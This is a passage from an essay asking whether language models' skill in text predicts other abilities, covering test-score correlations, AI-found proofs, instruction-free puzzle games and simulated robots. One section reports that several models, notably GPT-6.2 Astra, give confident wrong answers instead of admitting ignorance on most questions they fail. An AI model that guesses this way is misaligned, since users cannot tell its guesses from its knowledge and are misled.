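Two people can agree about every answer in a transcript and still disagree about whether it shows general intelligence, because they have different expectations about what else the witness can do. If success in text usually comes with success at other tasks, a questioner can infer those other abilities from a few hours of typed conversation. Otherwise, the conversation shows only the abilities the questioner tested.

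### Verbal and non-verbal scores

In people, verbal scores predict non-verbal ones fairly well. The widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has a verbal part, where people define words and say what two things have in common, and a visual part, where they copy patterns with coloured blocks and complete picture puzzles. In the publisher's trial of the fourth edition on a large American sample, the correlation between the two parts was about 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means someone above the median on the verbal part has about a 70% chance of being above it on the visual part too. Scores on both parts average 100, and people who score 130 on the verbal part average about 118 on the visual part.

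Psychologists still argue about why people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. A single general ability may help with every task, or good health and schooling may improve many separate abilities at once. Either way, the explanation depends on how people develop, and language models develop differently. Most people with a large vocabulary worked out what thousands of words mean after seeing or hearing each one only a few times, which suggests they learn quickly. A language model can match their score on a vocabulary test by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its score is weak evidence of how fast it would learn something new.

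Melanie Mitchell likewise argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill is often a guide to similar skills in people but not in AI. She says tests designed for people rely on the test-taker not having memorised large parts of the internet, so a result that predicts how a person will do elsewhere may not predict how a model will.

Language models' scores on different tasks are correlated, at least on written tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three broad abilities (reasoning, comprehension and predicting text) explained most of the differences in their scores. A year later, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people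 do. A single general factor summarised much of this pattern, but they left open whether it reflected intelligence or something closer to expertise.

Both studies are weak evidence about anything outside text, because all their tests used text. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, used a wider mix of tests and again found a general dimension. The next most important dimension distinguished models that were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fitted this pattern.

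Correlations also show only which models do better than others, not whether any of them can do the task. Suppose ten models score between 60% and 95% on a law exam and between 0% and 5% at folding shirts, and rank in the same order on both. The correlation would be close to perfect, even though none of them could reliably fold a shirt. To find out what success in text implies, researchers have to test how well the models do other kinds of work.

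### Proofs that anyone can check

A mathematical proof is still text, so writing one doesn't show that a model could do a physical task such as folding shirts. But a proof requires much more than conversational skill, and a competent reader can check it regardless of who wrote it.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement. On such a grid, doubling the number of points slightly more than doubles the number of such pairs, and the excess shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. The model found arrangements for which the excess does not shrink to zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed it can stay at roughly 1%, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

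OpenAI (2026) said that the proof came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and that no extra software had guided the search. Nine mathematicians then checked the argument. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. Bloom considered the original proof completely valid, but thought that he and the others had improved it significantly.

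Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it. He also suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which few people had seriously done because Erdős believed there was none. Gowers guessed that the whole series would be fairly short, since much of what the model used was already in the literature. He had first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things until it got lucky.

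The second example comes from quantum computing. A quantum computer can answer some questions about a long string of 0s and 1s with far fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs, if the string contains a special pattern. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions about most random strings, which have no such pattern, the saving can't be exponential. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. The proof built on earlier work by several mathematicians.

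In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Scott Aaronson (2026), who had posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, writes that he believed the proof before he understood it. He believed it because experts had gone through the argument and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had verified it.

There are better reasons to trust these proofs than to trust a convincing chat. In San Diego, GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it had a persona prompt, but Lean rejects an invalid step however the model presents it. A machine that interrogators can't tell from a person wins half its games by chance, but chance doesn't produce a long proof in which every step is correct. Nobody had solved either problem before, so the model can't have copied the solution from its training text. This answers Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's worry about familiar exam questions.

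A proof can be good evidence even when it is so hard to read that a witness who talked that way would do badly in a Turing test. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the mathematician Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She told him that the proof felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. No human seemed to have understood it yet, but the proof checker Lean had accepted it.

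The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to another of Aaronson's posts, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days.

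Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, so people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem. Successful proofs also don't show how often a model succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and announced solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That is a remarkable number of results, but someone who saw only those 372 would badly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem.

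### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out what each move does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

Although the games contain no words, a language model can play them entirely through text. Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, which software can write out as rows of numbers, with a different number for each colour. Ned Block's Martians see in much the same way. The model types the name of a move, or the position of a square to click on, and gets the next grid back.

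GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of this gap, which had looked like a clear case of ability not carrying over, to the test setup, the software that passes messages between the game and the model. The official setup didn't preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI preserved it and also let the model condense a long history into a shorter one, the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup.

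Newer models improved on both setups. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

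The headline of Constantin's news report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), credits the setup (usually called a "harness") with the near-perfect score. That is fair for the last 37 percentage points but misleading about the rest. The adapted setup lets the model reuse its own earlier reasoning, but it contains no information about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. Similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, so Astra's result also required a much better model.

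ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. So the model solved non-verbal puzzles partly by writing about them, as people do when a puzzle is too complicated to hold in their heads.

Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, and he felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he denied that the score proves general intelligence. He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games are new to the player, but unlike most jobs, each has a definite goal and responds at once to every move.

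### A language model with a body

Harnad objected to the typed test because people can also pick things up and use them. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The test covered ten household and industrial tasks. A model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and computer code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

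GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package.

When the robot had to move clothes from a chair into a washing machine, none of the models finished with a single item in the drum. They did little better with the dishwasher, getting five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. Most adults who can do the sum on the abacus can also put a shirt in a washing machine, as can many who can't do the sum. But the models' mathematical ability was a poor guide to how well they would do the laundry.

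One of the tasks resembles Turing's chess problem, in which the witness only had to announce the move that gave checkmate. The robot has to find such a move and then make it, finishing with the piece in the right place and the robot's hand open.

The results are still surprisingly good for systems that grew out of predicting text. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot controllers, put language models first and second in late November, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best controller completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Playground says most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

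In one case, people correctly guessed that an ability shown on a computer would carry over to a robot. OpenAI had shown that GPT-6 Astra could build detailed three-dimensional models of objects such as a car transmission. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, this led people to ask whether it could also control a robot. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five attempts it had painted a very good Golden Gate Bridge. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, and people are less likely to post their failures. But such guesses would often be right if models that were good at one task tended to be good at others.

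### Where ability runs out

The model that did best with the robot was much worse at admitting that it didn't know something. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that Artificial Analysis also runs, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The firm reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In late October the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

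These percentages cover only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. At 4%, it gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times. So a model with a high rate can be right most of the time, but its user can't easily tell which answers are guesses.

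Most employers would find it very odd if a person could solve research problems but invented a source whenever memory failed. The combination is unsurprising in a model, because training can reward a confident answer in one area and careful reasoning in another. But a questioner can discover this weakness through text alone, by asking for facts that hardly anybody knows and counting how often the witness admits ignorance.

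Mitchell's essay is about this kind of unevenness, which people call "jagged intelligence". The essay refers to late 2025 as "last fall", so it dates from 2026, but its examples are older. One is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like the kiwis' size made several models do much worse. In another example, GPT-4 was very good at programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse at later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier problems.

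Mitchell's examples are poor guides to what models could do by the end of 2026, when they were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Her general claim has held up better, since models' abilities with the abacus and the washing machine differ as sharply as any in the essay.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his group reached a harsher verdict with a test based on compression. A string such as 010101010101 is easy to compress because a very short program can print it. A system that has found the program can also predict how the string continues, which a system that only remembers similar strings may not be able to do. The group asked language models to find such programs and make such predictions for increasingly complex problems. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that the models soon struggled, and that newer versions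 did worse than older ones. Zenil thinks developers have been training their models to do well on tests built around human intelligence.

If Zenil is right, models can improve on familiar tests while getting worse at something more basic, which would be strong evidence that success in text doesn't carry over to other tasks. But the interview appeared in June 2026 and mentions only ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Whichever versions the group tested came before GPT-6 Astra, which was very good at working out unfamiliar rules. Zenil was also looking for superintelligence, which he defines as flawless and agrees no human could have. A model could fall well short of that and still be as generally intelligent as a person.

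Zenil moved a little in the other direction. He told Nautilus he was surprised by how far pure language models had come. He now thinks the people who expected general intelligence to emerge from pattern matching and more data were more right than he had believed.

### Sharing the credit

People chose the problems, built the software around the models and often tidied up the results, so it isn't obvious how much of a success is due to the model. The content of the help matters more than the amount. A program that stores a model's notes is like the paper a mathematician writes on, and adds no information about the problem. A hint to look for a counterexample is only a few words long, but in the unit distance problem it would have removed one of the main obstacles.

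Good software can make up for a weaker model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a setup in which many copies of a model work on a problem and pass partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Its developers gave the unit distance problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro with no internet access. After 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution, which OpenAI's model had found in one attempt. But the developers already knew that Erdős had been wrong, so their wording of the question could have hinted at the answer.

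Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell how much of a result came from the language model and how much from other software. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's software and the Anthropic model each contributed to the proof of his conjecture. Zenil says that the systems now proving theorems are no longer just language models, because developers connect them to programs that follow formal rules. That may be true of many, but it fits badly with OpenAI's description of the unit distance result.

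In robotics, outside help can supply the ability being tested. In tests before the November ones, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In that setup, the model decides where the robot should go and the controller keeps it upright. Typing questions to the model would tell a person something about the first ability but nothing about the second.

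This matters a great deal to somebody who has seen a model succeed with one setup and wants to predict how it will do with another. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score could differ by more than 30 percentage points depending on the setup. Somebody who only wants to know whether a system can do a job can mostly ignore this, as long as they test it with the software it will use at work.

### Models that have seen pictures

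These systems are still called "language models" partly out of habit. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay about letting AI control physical robots, uses the term for agents that evolved from language models but now also handle other kinds of input. The simulated humanoid had a camera, which a model that had never learned from images could hardly have used.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test that the data company Toloka ran with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it chose from a list of ready-made movements using written descriptions. It succeeded 90% of the time, on a harder task, when it used images from the robot's cameras and could choose its own movements. That extra freedom may explain some of the improvement, but the result fits Browning and LeCun's view that words are a poor way to describe shapes and movements.

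So these models can't refute Browning and LeCun's claim, which was about systems trained on language alone. If a robot finds the cup because its model learned from millions of photographs, we can't tell how well it would have done with a model trained only on text.

Such models are still evidence about what a questioner can learn by typing. An employer who interviews a cook by letter wants to know whether good letters predict good meals, and doesn't mind that the cook learned in a kitchen. Likewise, Astra's success with the robot is a case of a system that was excellent in text and also good at something else, wherever it learned the skill. But the prediction may depend on training that isn't apparent from the text. A fair test would take two models with equal scores on typed exams, only one of which had learned from images, and give both the same robot, with software that describes the scene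 in words for the model that can't see. If the model without image training did much worse, a questioner would need to know how a witness had learned before judging its physical skills from what it typed.
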